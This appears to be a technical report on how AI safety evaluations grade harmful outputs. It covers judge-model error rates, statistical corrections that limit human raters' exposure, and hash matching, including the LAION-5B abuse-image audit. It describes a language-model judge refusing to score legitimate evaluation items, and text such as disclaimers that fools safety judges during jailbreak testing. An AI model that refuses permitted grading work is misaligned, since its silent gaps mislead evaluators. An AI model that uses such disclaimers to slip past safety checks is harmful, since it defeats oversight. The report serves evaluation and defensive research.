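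All four judges also date from 2024. The researchers left out commercial models partly because sending them harmful material to judge often led to account suspensions. A current language model with good instructions might do considerably better.

#### One set of answers, several harm rates

A reported harm rate means little unless the evaluator names the judge, because judges differ so much. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared GPT-4o with another company's judge, which labelled fewer answers harmful in every language. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three language models all agreed on only about 22 percent of roughly 280,000 answers. Two of those models were small, and some answers were to general-knowledge questions, so this level of agreement is probably close to a worst case.

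The choice of judge can change which model looks safest. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same 600 answers from four models. All eight agreed on 55.5 percent of the answers, and any of the four models could rank safest, depending on the judge.

### What goes wrong, and what helps

#### Disclaimers and style

Disagreements in the government exercise were most often about answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these answers because of the warning.

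Zhou and colleagues measured this kind of error. They added a fixed piece of text, such as a disclaimer, before or after each answer and left the answer unchanged, so any change in the verdict was a mistake by the judge. Most judges were barely affected. But when a brief refusal came before a harmful answer, GPT-4o-mini changed 58 of its 291 correct verdicts (19.9 percent) from unsafe to safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.4 percent. Llama Guard 4 changed 12.3 percent of its verdicts when the added text falsely claimed an educational purpose. No addition affected gpt-oss-safeguard by more than its normal variation between runs.

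GPT-4o-mini's error rate fell from 19.9 to 1.7 percent when the researchers told it to ignore tone and disclaimers and grade only usable harmful content, as StrongREJECT does. The original instructions had already warned that a refusal followed by harmful detail is unsafe, so adding a rule about disclaimers may not be enough. Asking the model three times and taking the majority verdict lowered the rate only from 19.9 to 18.2 percent, because the model mostly made the same mistake each time.

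The errors were concentrated in certain kinds of harm. The brief refusal changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 46 percent of the harmful answers about disinformation and 44 percent of the sexual ones, but on none of the 17 about malware and hacking. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmful computer code is easier to distinguish from the text around it than harmful prose is. An evaluator who validated a judge on hacking alone would be badly misled about its accuracy on sexual content.

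Length can also affect verdicts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found in 2025 that apologetic or wordy phrasing could sway safety judges. Instructions to grade only the content ought to help with this too, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test the effect of length separately.

#### A willing tone

Judges also make the opposite mistake, marking a harmless answer as harmful because it sounds cooperative. Zhou and colleagues added a sentence promising information to the start of 300 refusals. A keyword-based judge had correctly classified 287 of the originals as refusals, but it marked all 287 as unsafe once they began with the new sentence. The other judges changed at most 2.3 percent of their verdicts.

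Real answers are harder to grade, because a model under attack may sound willing and then drift off the subject or leave out anything harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people judged 5,205 of the 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, or 78 percent, to be harmless (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). The raters counted dangerous instructions as harmful even if they wouldn't work, so incompetent answers don't explain the gap. StrongREJECT was designed to avoid mistaking willingness for harm, so telling a judge to grade the content evidently doesn't fully solve the problem.

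Repeated attempts make false alarms much more serious. Evaluators often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the answers it produces. If a judge has specificity $s$ and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ harmless answers is

$$1 - s^n$$

An automated grader with a specificity of 99 percent wrongly flags 1 percent of safe responses. Over 100 attempts at the same request, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63 percent if the errors are independent. So a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on most requests. One study tested an attack method that made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it appeared to be the most effective attack, but it ranked as the least effective once the researchers accounted for false alarms.

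The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request, instead of stopping at the first, to make it more likely that at least one is a real violation. Evaluators can also use human labels to correct the total, but this requires people to read more of the answers.

#### Unfamiliar models

A judge that works well on one model's answers may work badly on another's. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45 percent of the answers that one of Meta's Llama models gave to plain harmful requests, and 58 percent of those from a larger Google model. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The brief refusal changed its verdict on 39 percent of harmful answers from one older open model and 26 percent from another, but on only 8 percent of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Errors like these can make one model look safer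 than another when they differ only in how they write.

Using several automated judges may not correct their errors, because they often make the same mistakes. On some of the requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Their average scores didn't clearly match the human ratings either.

The researchers also tried dropping the requests that were hardest to judge. Keeping the easiest 41 of 100 raised the judges' average accuracy to 70 percent, from either 57 or 53 percent (the paper gives both). This makes the score more trustworthy but narrows what it measures. If subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, a benchmark built this way will contain fewer requests for propaganda, and a model could produce a lot of it without lowering its score.

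Vij and colleagues recommend trying out different judges and instructions before a test, and they refined their own judge's instructions this way. They also suggest having software pass borderline answers to people, which they left for later work. Even with both steps, researchers would still need fresh human labels to check the judge on each new model. This labeling is sometimes unpaid, as in the *Disentangling Language Effects* study, where the labelers were graduate student volunteers.

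#### Judges that refuse to judge

A language model trained to avoid harmful material may decline to grade it. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a Brazilian Portuguese model, used Claude to score answers on a benchmark with six safety questions. Claude refused to score answers to two of the questions, whatever the answers contained. The software averaged the scores for the other four without indicating that any were missing.

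The developers reported the number of scored items beside each result and counted the judge's refusals. Readers can then see how many items are missing scores, but those items remain ungraded. If the judge declines to grade the worst answers, the tested model will look safer than it is, just as it does when human raters skip them. The evaluators can try another judge or ask a person to grade the items the first one refused. That person sees fewer items than before, but a larger proportion of them are severe.

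### What OpenAI discloses about its own grading

AI companies publish safety results in system cards, reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's recent cards describe a process in which machines do much of both the finding and the grading of harmful outputs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests that used a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train the model, since a model might learn to resist one attacker without becoming safer in general. In a second test, other automated attackers held conversations with the model and changed their approach based on its answers. The model passes this second test only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt, so the grader needs very high specificity, because wrongly marking one safe answer as unsafe would fail the model. OpenAI also reports results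 on difficult requests from human red-teamers.

The main measure for difficult requests is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's answers and actions comply with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI mentions "graders" when describing these tests but doesn't state how many verdicts came from models and how many from people. It also warns that graders, policies and test sets change, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different cards. An apparent improvement could come from a new grader.

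OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes an automated evaluation that gave the image generator prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, then sorted the results. For the main model, 77.0 percent of the prompts led to a safe picture, 21.9 percent led to an unsafe one that the safety software blocked, and 1.09 percent led to an unsafe one that a user would have seen. OpenAI acknowledges that the automated labels may contain errors but gives no error rate. The card mentions human reviewers only when discussing users who try to misuse the product for biological harm. It also does not state whether the software that graded the pictures was independent of the software that blocked them.

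Even a rare grading error could matter. In the sexual category, 0.52 percent of prompts led to an unsafe picture that a user would have seen, which is equivalent to one prompt in 193. If the test used only 193 prompts, a single missed picture would mean the true rate was twice the reported one. To find it, someone would have to look through the pictures the software had passed as safe.

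## How many outputs must people still read?

People often need to read only a few hundred outputs per model to estimate how often it produces harmful material, and most of those outputs can be harmless. They may need to read thousands to show that an automated judge has missed almost nothing. An audit sample helps with both tasks, because raters' labels show how often the judge is wrong, and evaluators can then correct its count of harmful outputs.

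Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and the judge flags 500 of them. The judge catches 90 percent of harmful answers (a sensitivity of 0.90) and wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless ones (a specificity of 0.97).

### Correcting the judge's total

Some flags are harmful outputs that the judge has caught, and the rest are harmless ones that it has flagged by mistake. If $\theta$ is the true rate of harm, $f$ the flagged rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity, then

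$$f = Se \cdot \theta + (1 - Sp)(1 - \theta)$$

Collecting the terms that contain $\theta$ gives $f = (Se + Sp - 1)\theta + (1 - Sp)$, and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends it for language-model judges. In the example, the true rate is 0.02 divided by 0.87, or about 2.3 percent, so about 230 of the 10,000 answers are harmful. The judge flags 207 of them and misses 23. Its other 293 flags are false alarms.

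The formula fails if the judge flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the denominator is then zero, because the flags carry no information about harm.

When harm is rare, the corrected rate depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. Lowering the specificity from 0.97 to 0.96 would halve the corrected rate, to 1.2 percent, while lowering the sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 would raise it only to 2.6 percent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at the social media company Pinterest. If one view in a thousand is of content that breaks the rules, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless view in a thousand, about half its flags are false. The paper's rule of thumb is to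 apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the chatbot example, the false-alarm rate is well over half the measured rate.

This helps raters, because measuring specificity means reading harmless outputs. Raters would have to read about 140 harmful outputs to measure a sensitivity of 90 percent to within five points, and the extra precision would hardly change the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a rule for dividing a fixed number of human labels between the two kinds of output. In the example, the rule works out to roughly ten harmless outputs for every harmful one.

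However, the corrected rate can be less precise than an estimate that ignores the judge. Suppose evaluators estimate both of the judge's error rates from a random audit of 500 outputs, about 12 of them harmful. The corrected rate then has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. If they instead reported the share of those 500 outputs that raters found harmful, the margin would be about 1.3 points.

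According to the same paper, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85 percent on both for the correction to beat human labels alone, even in the most favourable case. The paper's formula implies that this threshold rises to about 98 percent when the harm rate is 2.3 percent. None of the seven judges tested on data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

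### Reusing an old audit

The correction is most useful when evaluators already know the judge's error rates. If they could measure these once and apply them to every new model, they would spare raters a lot of reading. This works even if the new model is much more or less harmful than the old one, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

A judge's error rates often differ from one model to another. Suppose a second chatbot also gives harmful answers 2.3 percent of the time, but writes in a way that lowers the judge's specificity to 0.95. The judge will flag about 7 percent of its answers. An evaluator who corrects this figure using the specificity of 0.97 measured on the first chatbot will report a harm rate of 4.5 percent, nearly double the true rate.

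*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality by the denominator of the formula, $J = Se + Sp - 1$, which is 0.87 in the chatbot example. On biology questions from an exam-style benchmark, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. A small $J$ magnifies any mistake in the error rates, and one comparison based on a shared audit ranked the wrong model as more accurate with high confidence.

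Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model before sharing an audit between them. Raters therefore have to read some outputs from every new model, at least until the judge has proved consistent across several models.

### What raters see when they check

Raters who read all 500 flagged outputs see about 207 harmful ones, or two in every five. They learn how many flags were right but nothing about the 9,500 outputs the judge passed as safe.

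Suppose they also read 300 of those, chosen at random. On average they will see fewer than one harmful output (0.7), and nearly half the time they will see none. Finding none doesn't show that the judge missed none. If a share $x$ of the unflagged outputs is harmful, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones in a row is about

$$(1 - x)^{300}$$

This chance falls to 5 percent when $x$ is about 1 percent, so the raters can be 95 percent confident only that the share is below 1 percent. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about $3/n$ when none of the $n$ outputs is harmful. One percent of 9,500 is 95 outputs, four times the number the judge actually missed. If the judge had missed 95, its sensitivity would be only 69 percent.

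Checking for misses therefore exposes raters to little harm but is slow. About one unflagged output in 413 is harmful, a rate roughly 170 times lower than for flagged outputs. But to lower the limit to a tenth of a percent, raters would have to read 3,000 outputs in a row without finding a harmful one, which would take 50 hours at a minute each. In this example they would almost certainly find one sooner, because 3,000 unflagged outputs would contain about seven harmful ones.

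People are also more likely to overlook something when it is rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping and Caplin (2026) studied this on a medical crowdsourcing platform. One of their remedies is to adjust how many positive cases appear among the items on which labellers receive feedback. In a safety audit, this would mean mixing in harmful outputs whose labels are already known, which would restore some of the exposure the audit was meant to avoid.

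### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge without calculating its sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average over all the outputs and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels in the audit sample:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(H_j - J_j)$$

Here $N$ is the number of outputs, $m$ is the number audited, $J_i$ is the judge's label, and $H_j$ is the rater's label. Both labels are 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.

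Suppose raters read 500 random outputs and find 12 harmful ones, while the judge flags 30 of the same 500. The judge has overcounted by 18 outputs, or 3.6 percentage points. Subtracting this from the 5 percent of outputs the judge flags overall gives an estimated harmful rate of 1.4 percent.

This method is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the audit is random, but any single estimate can be far off. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the precision of several methods. In the example, PPI has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, compared with 1.8 for the Rogan–Gladen correction and 1.3 for human labels alone. PPI is less precise than human labels alone here because the judge's false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove.

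A tuned version, known as PPI++, weights the judge's labels to make the margin of error as small as possible. It starts with the raters' own result, 12 in 500 or 2.4 percent. The judge flagged 6 percent of the audit but only 5 percent of all outputs, so the audit probably contains slightly too many harmful ones. PPI++ multiplies this one-point difference by the best weight, about 0.39, and subtracts the result, which lowers the estimate to 2.0 percent. The margin of error falls to about 1.1 points, roughly what 750 human labels would give without the judge.

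#### When it saves reading

A better judge would save much more human reading. If the specificity rose from 0.97 to 0.995, 500 labels would give as precise an estimate as more than 1,500. Running a poor judge on more outputs helps far less. In *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents to answer questions, 200 human labels gave an interval 0.094 wide. Adding 5,000 labels from a judge with many false positives narrowed it only to 0.080.

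Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that methods like PPI can save at most half the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. In a safety test, this limit applies when the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model produces harmful outputs. It applies in the example, where the judge is wrong on 3.2 percent of the outputs and only 2.3 percent are harmful. As models become safer, their judges will have to improve just as fast to avoid the limit.

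With very small audits, even the tuned version can be worse than human labels alone, because evaluators must estimate the judge's weight from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how closely the judge must track human labels for the method to help, and the requirement is stricter for smaller audits. A random audit of 100 outputs would contain only about two harmful ones, too few to show how well the judge detects them.

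#### Testing against a limit

Sometimes evaluators only need to know whether the harm rate is below a set limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the share of outputs the judge would flag at that harm rate, then lowers that share to allow for uncertainty about the judge.

Suppose the limit in the example is 3 percent harmful answers. The judge would flag 5.6 percent of the answers from a model exactly at that limit. If evaluators know the judge's error rates only from a random audit of 500 outputs, they must lower the passing threshold to about 4.2 percent flagged to keep the risk of passing an unsafe model to 5 percent. The chatbot, with 5 percent flagged, would then fail even though its true rate of harmful answers is 2.3 percent. Most of the gap between 5.6 and 4.2 percent comes from uncertainty about the judge's specificity, so reading more harmless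 outputs would be the best way to narrow it.

### Choosing which outputs to read

Evaluators can get a more precise estimate from the same amount of reading by sorting the outputs into groups, or strata, according to the judge's scores. Raters read a random sample from each group, and evaluators weight each group's result by the group's size. This prevents the sample from containing too many or too few flagged outputs by chance.

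In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on existing human labels of which answers people preferred and whether evidence supported an answer. Dividing the outputs into ten groups and sampling each in proportion to its size gave most of the benefit of having a judge. Correcting the result afterwards, as PPI does, reduced the squared error by at most another 5.3 percent, even with ideal settings. The two methods use much the same information, so an evaluator who does one well gains little from adding the other.

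An unequal sample can be more precise. According to a classic formula called Neyman allocation, the number of outputs to read from each group should be proportional to

$$\text{size of the group} \times \text{standard deviation of its human labels}$$

The standard deviation is highest where harmful and harmless outputs are evenly mixed. In the example, the flagged group is the most evenly mixed, so the most efficient sample also exposes raters to more harm. The table compares several ways to audit the 10,000 outputs.

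| Audit | Flagged outputs read | Unflagged outputs read | Harmful outputs seen | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 at random | about 25 | about 475 | 12 | 1.28 |
| 500 in proportion to group size | 25 | 475 | 12 | 1.03 |
| 500 by Neyman allocation | 173 | 327 | 72 | 0.58 |
| All flagged, plus 300 unflagged | 500 | 300 | 208 | 0.52 |
| Fewer flagged, more unflagged | 100 | 1,000 | 44 | 0.51 |

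Reading every flagged output is a poor use of raters. The last two audits are about equally precise, but raters in the final one see 164 fewer harmful outputs while doing 300 more readings. The smallest margins are rough because they depend on a handful of missed outputs. If raters find no misses, evaluators should use the rule of three instead.

Evaluators have to estimate the standard deviations in advance, often from the judge's own confidence. When Liu and colleagues tested this on 19 question-answering systems, the effect on squared error ranged from a 50 percent reduction to a 72 percent increase. In the worst case, the judge rated a group of answers as almost certain to have good evidence, so the method cut the number of human labels for that group from 25 to five. People found that only 77 percent of those answers had good evidence. A safety judge that is confidently wrong would similarly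 lead the method to collect fewer human labels on the outputs it misjudges.

Active sampling chooses outputs where the judge seems least certain, and some versions update the choice as labels come in. One such method in the same study beat its own version of random sampling for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat simple proportional groups for only four. Evaluators should probably start with proportional groups and use a more complex method only if a trial shows a benefit.

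Dobi and colleagues favour risky content in another way. Items with higher risk scores and more views are more likely to be selected, and the final calculation gives less weight to items that were more likely to be selected. Using the risk scores made Pinterest's samples 6 to 11 times richer in violations. A language model does most of the labelling, but the people who check its labels read items from the same kind of sample, so they also see a higher proportion of violations.

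Showing raters a sample with a higher share of violations doesn't necessarily increase their total exposure, because the sample can be smaller. In the researchers' simulation, using risk scores raised the share of violations from 0.5 to 1.9 percent and narrowed the margin of error by 46 percent. Matching that precision without the scores would require labeling about 3.4 times as many outputs, which would contain nearly as many violations, so the scores mainly save reading time.

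### Sending only disputed cases to people

Another way to reduce the reading is to let the judge decide the clear cases and send people only those where it is unsure or several judges disagree. This should improve the verdicts on difficult outputs, but it can't give a reliable harm rate on its own, because nobody checks the cases where the judges are confident. Judges can also agree and all be wrong, as they were on some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

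*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that has the judge abstain when it is uncertain and guarantees a minimum rate of agreement with people on the cases it decides. Such a guarantee can mean very little for rare harms, because a judge that called all 10,000 outputs in the example safe would easily meet a 95 percent guarantee.

Evaluators can fix this by also having people read a random sample of the undisputed cases. This adds little exposure because most of these cases will be harmless. By the rule of three, however, if people find no errors in n sampled cases, evaluators can only conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate among undisputed cases is below about 3/n.

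### Leaving out the worst material

All these methods depend on knowing each output's chance of reaching a rater. An audit doesn't meet this condition if raters skip the worst material or an employer removes it to protect them.

Suppose raters receive 100 of the 500 flagged outputs, 41 of those 100 are harmful, and the raters skip the 20 most disturbing. They would then find 21 harmful outputs among the 80 they read, which gives an estimate of 131 harmful outputs among all 500 instead of 207. A larger audit with the same skipping rule would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

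The Rogan–Gladen formula can instead overestimate the harm rate. If the most severe outputs are the easiest for a judge to recognise, an audit of milder ones will make the judge look less sensitive than it is. If evaluators estimated the sensitivity at 0.75 instead of 0.90, the formula would give a harm rate of 2.8 percent.

Evaluators can disclose the gap by reporting a range. In the example, between 21 and 41 of the 100 flagged outputs are harmful, depending on how many of the 20 skipped outputs are. Evaluators can narrow the range by asking a trained volunteer to read five randomly chosen skipped outputs, and counting each as four. This removes the bias without anyone having to read the other 15, although the estimate is less precise.

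## What can hash databases detect, and what do they miss?

Hash databases can detect copies of images that someone has already identified as harmful, without anyone having to look at the copies. They can't tell whether a new image is harmful, so they are nearly useless for judging what an AI image generator produces, but much better suited to checking its training images.

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. A hash database lists the codes of known harmful files, so software can check a picture by calculating its code and searching the list. Organisations can share the list without sharing the files.

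### Exact copies and near copies

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, identifies exact copies. Cole (2026) explains in *Similarity at scale* that changing a single bit of a file produces a completely different hash. Accidental false matches are therefore extremely unlikely, but a copy with even the smallest edit goes undetected.

Pictures often change as they spread, because services compress them and people resize them or add text. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, a study from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) point out that whenever software fails to recognise an altered copy, somebody has to look at the same material again. They conservatively estimate that this happens hundreds of thousands of times a year in Australian law enforcement alone.

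A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of how an image looks, and it changes little when someone resizes or lightly edits the image. Facebook released one called PDQ in 2019 for anyone to use. pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), the documentation for a version of the software, describes five steps:

1. Shrink the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. Drop the colour, leaving only brightness.
3. Blur the result and shrink it again, to 64 by 64.
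4. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. Keep the 256 numbers that describe the broadest patterns.
5. Replace each number with 1 if it is above the median of the 256, and with 0 if it isn't.

An example with eight numbers instead of 256 shows why small edits change the hash very little. Suppose the transform gives 9, 2, 7, 1, 8, 3, 6 and 4. The median is 5, so the hash is 10101010. Compressing the picture might change the last two numbers to 5 and 6. The median is now 5.5, and the hash becomes 10101001.

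To compare two hashes, software counts the positions where they differ, a total known as the Hamming distance:

$$d(a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^{256} |a_i - b_i|$$

In the small example, the distance is 2. Meta recommends treating two PDQ hashes as a match if they differ in 31 or fewer of their 256 bits. Cole reports that compressing one picture changed 2 bits of its hash, resizing it changed 10, adding visual noise changed 14, and trimming ten pixels changed 18. All four copies would count as matches. A completely different picture differed by 120 bits.

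The hashes of two unrelated pictures should differ in about half their bits, as if each bit were set by a coin toss. McKeown and Buchanan (2023) confirmed this in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques* with about 50 million comparisons between photographs from Flickr. The average distance was 128 bits and the standard deviation was about 8, so the threshold of 31 is roughly 12 standard deviations below the average, and chance alone would almost never produce a match. The closest pair still differed by only 10 bits, perhaps because Flickr users often upload several nearly identical shots.

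Pictures with very little detail, such as a photo of a blank wall, produce unreliable hashes. PDQ therefore gives each picture a quality score from 0 to 100, and Meta recommends discarding the hashes of pictures that score below 50.

### PhotoDNA

PhotoDNA is the standard tool for finding CSAM. Microsoft made it available about ten years before Facebook released PDQ. Microsoft hasn't published the full method, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, reconstructs the likely steps from public information. The software converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping blocks. In each block it measures how sharply the brightness changes in four directions, which gives 144 numbers from 0 to 255 for the whole picture. Two pictures match if their numbers are close enough, though Steinebach knows of no official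 threshold.

Steinebach also cites a claim, attributed to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), that PhotoDNA makes fewer than one false match in a trillion and misses fewer than 2 percent of known images. Steinebach warns that the false-match figure may rest partly on mathematical assumptions and may be unrealistically low. Few outsiders can check because Microsoft controls access to PhotoDNA, which is why McKeown and Buchanan left it out of their comparison.

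### Who keeps the lists

Several organisations keep lists of known material:

- NCMEC receives the reports that American online services must make when they become aware of apparent CSAM, and it keeps hashes of known images.
- The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in the UK has an agreement with prosecutors that lets its staff view and hold illegal images for their work.
- The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity, runs Project Arachnid, which searches the web for known images and sends removal notices to the companies hosting them.
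- The UK's Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), which the Home Office developed, holds millions of files that police have found during investigations.
- The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) lets companies share hashes of terrorist content.

Before an image is added to a hash list, an analyst or police officer usually views it, decides whether it is illegal and may grade its severity. Software then calculates the hash. Facebook removes the terrorist propaganda it identifies, hashes it in several ways and shares the hashes through GIFCT, including with smaller companies, according to *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (Davis and Rosen, 2019). A match is less conclusive for propaganda than for CSAM, because the same footage might appear in a recruitment video or a news report.

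A single viewing can therefore support any number of later checks, but the people who do the first viewing still have to view a lot of material. In 2025 the IWF confirmed 311,610 reports of material that contained or linked to CSAM, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet.

The clearest case of detection without exposure is a scan that officers use at the UK border. The Act lets them require a traveller to unlock a phone or laptop that they reasonably suspect holds CSAM. Software then takes about 15 seconds to search the device for files listed in CAID. If it finds one, the officer gets an alert but never sees the picture. The scan doesn't download the files or look for anything else.

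This design also makes the scan miss anything that isn't in CAID, such as pictures an offender has just taken. In trials, 44 travellers' devices were examined with their owners' consent. Seventy percent yielded useful intelligence, a third of it relevant to child protection. The government doesn't report how many devices contained known files, so these figures can't show how accurate the scan is.

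### False matches, evasion and secrecy

Perceptual hashing compares pictures rather than the objects they show, according to Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology*. It might therefore match similar pictures of different objects, and it would miss a very different picture of the same object. For example, a second photograph of the same abuse, taken from another angle, could go undetected.

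Short hashes cause more false matches because they keep less information. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of training images, used a simpler method that produces 64-bit hashes. Some unrelated pictures with similar layouts had hashes that differed by only one bit. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) found that, for two kinds of 64-bit hash, no matching threshold could keep false matches down to one in 100 million comparisons.

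Even a false match rate of one in 100 million comparisons may be too high. If a platform checks a million uploads against a list of a million hashes, it makes a trillion comparisons and would get 10,000 false matches at that rate. Someone has to review them, or the platform risks reporting innocent people for a serious crime. A stricter threshold reduces the false matches but misses more altered copies, the same trade-off that evaluators face with an automated judge.

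Offenders may also edit a picture to avoid a match. Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 abuse images from ten police investigations, with a 30-bit threshold. It matched 99.96 percent of the images after their file format was changed, but missed just over half after a more intrusive alteration. Police can store extra hashes for altered versions of each picture, but this slows the search and makes false matches more likely. Steinebach notes that an attacker could also alter a harmless picture so that it matches a listed one. A match is therefore a good reason to investigate but not proof of guilt.

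Keeping hash lists secret makes evasion harder, because offenders who had the lists could keep editing a picture until it stopped matching. Secrecy may also protect victims. Steinebach mentions recent experiments in which researchers used software to recreate pictures from their PhotoDNA hashes, though some of the detail may have come from the software's training data.

Restricting access to hash-matching tools may shut out people with good reasons to use them. Microsoft gives PhotoDNA to police for free, but its licence largely limits use to organisations that deal directly with child exploitation, according to Dalins and colleagues. In *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, a member of the non-profit LAION said that LAION probably didn't have all of NCMEC's hashes. Without the full set, an organisation that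 collects pictures from the web can't check them against everything NCMEC already knows about.

### A new image has no entry

Suppose an evaluator checks 10,000 AI-generated pictures against every hash list in the world. The search would probably find no matches, whether the pictures were all harmless or all showed abuse, because newly generated pictures have no entries in the lists. The evaluator would therefore learn almost nothing from the result. The lists' sensitivity to new abuse material would be close to zero.

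A perceptual hash could still detect a generated image that closely copies a picture from the model's training data, if the original's hash was in the database. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) cites research in which image generators, given particular captions, produced pictures almost identical to ones they were trained on.

The database keepers can also add AI-generated images after someone has found and reviewed them. The IWF assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos across 2024 and 2025. Listing them would help platforms block copies, but it wouldn't help an evaluator judge a new model's outputs.

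### The LAION-5B audit

Hash matching works much better on training data, because training data consists of pictures already in circulation. In the most important example, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory audited LAION-5B, a dataset used to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. He published the results in December 2023 (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*).

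LAION-5B contains about 5.85 billion entries. Each has a link to a picture on the web, its caption and other details, including a score for how likely the picture is to be unsafe. LAION (2023) stressed that it distributed only links. Anyone training a model on the dataset had to download the pictures, which would include any illegal ones.

The audit followed a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found a link with a Spanish caption that appeared to describe child exploitation. The first sample produced no matches, but the team kept looking. Thiel described the work in an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023).

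#### How the team searched without looking

Thiel's team couldn't check the whole dataset because Microsoft's online PhotoDNA service accepted about five requests a second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion entries would have taken 37 years. The team instead started with the entries that seemed most likely to be illegal, based largely on LAION's own scores.

The team sent each entry's link to the PhotoDNA service, which fetched the picture and compared it with known CSAM. The team never downloaded the pictures. It passed the links that matched to C3P, whose staff can legally view such material. C3P confirmed which pictures were abusive, rejected any false matches, and identified pictures where nobody could tell the person's age by sight.

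The team then used the confirmed matches to find more. Software can represent the content of a picture as a list of numbers, so that pictures with similar themes have similar numbers. LAION had already calculated these numbers for its dataset, and the team used them to search for the entries closest to each confirmed match, called its nearest neighbours. In one part of the dataset, searching from 27 matches returned 2,773 results, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. The PhotoDNA service then checked the new candidates. It was important to confirm the first matches because, as Thiel explained, a picture of a toaster among them would have led the search to irrelevant pictures.

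NCMEC also let the team use its database of cryptographic hashes. LAION's records included such hashes for many pictures, so the team could compare the two lists without downloading any pictures. The comparison found only exact copies, but unlike PhotoDNA, it could detect pictures that had since disappeared from the web.

The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that its researchers viewed no abuse content. Specialists at C3P had to view some, but only a tiny fraction of what a manual search would have required.

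#### What the audit found

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the team found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The other 2,218 weren't necessarily false alarms, because C3P confirmed matches only where it could.

Even the larger figure is only about one entry in 1.8 million. A random sample of a million entries would more likely than not have contained none, so checking even a large sample by hand could easily have made the dataset look clean.

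The audit's count was probably too low, because about 30 percent of the links the team checked were dead and the lists of known material are incomplete. Thiel told Hendrix that the real total was probably at least 30 percent larger, and guessed it could be two to five times as large.

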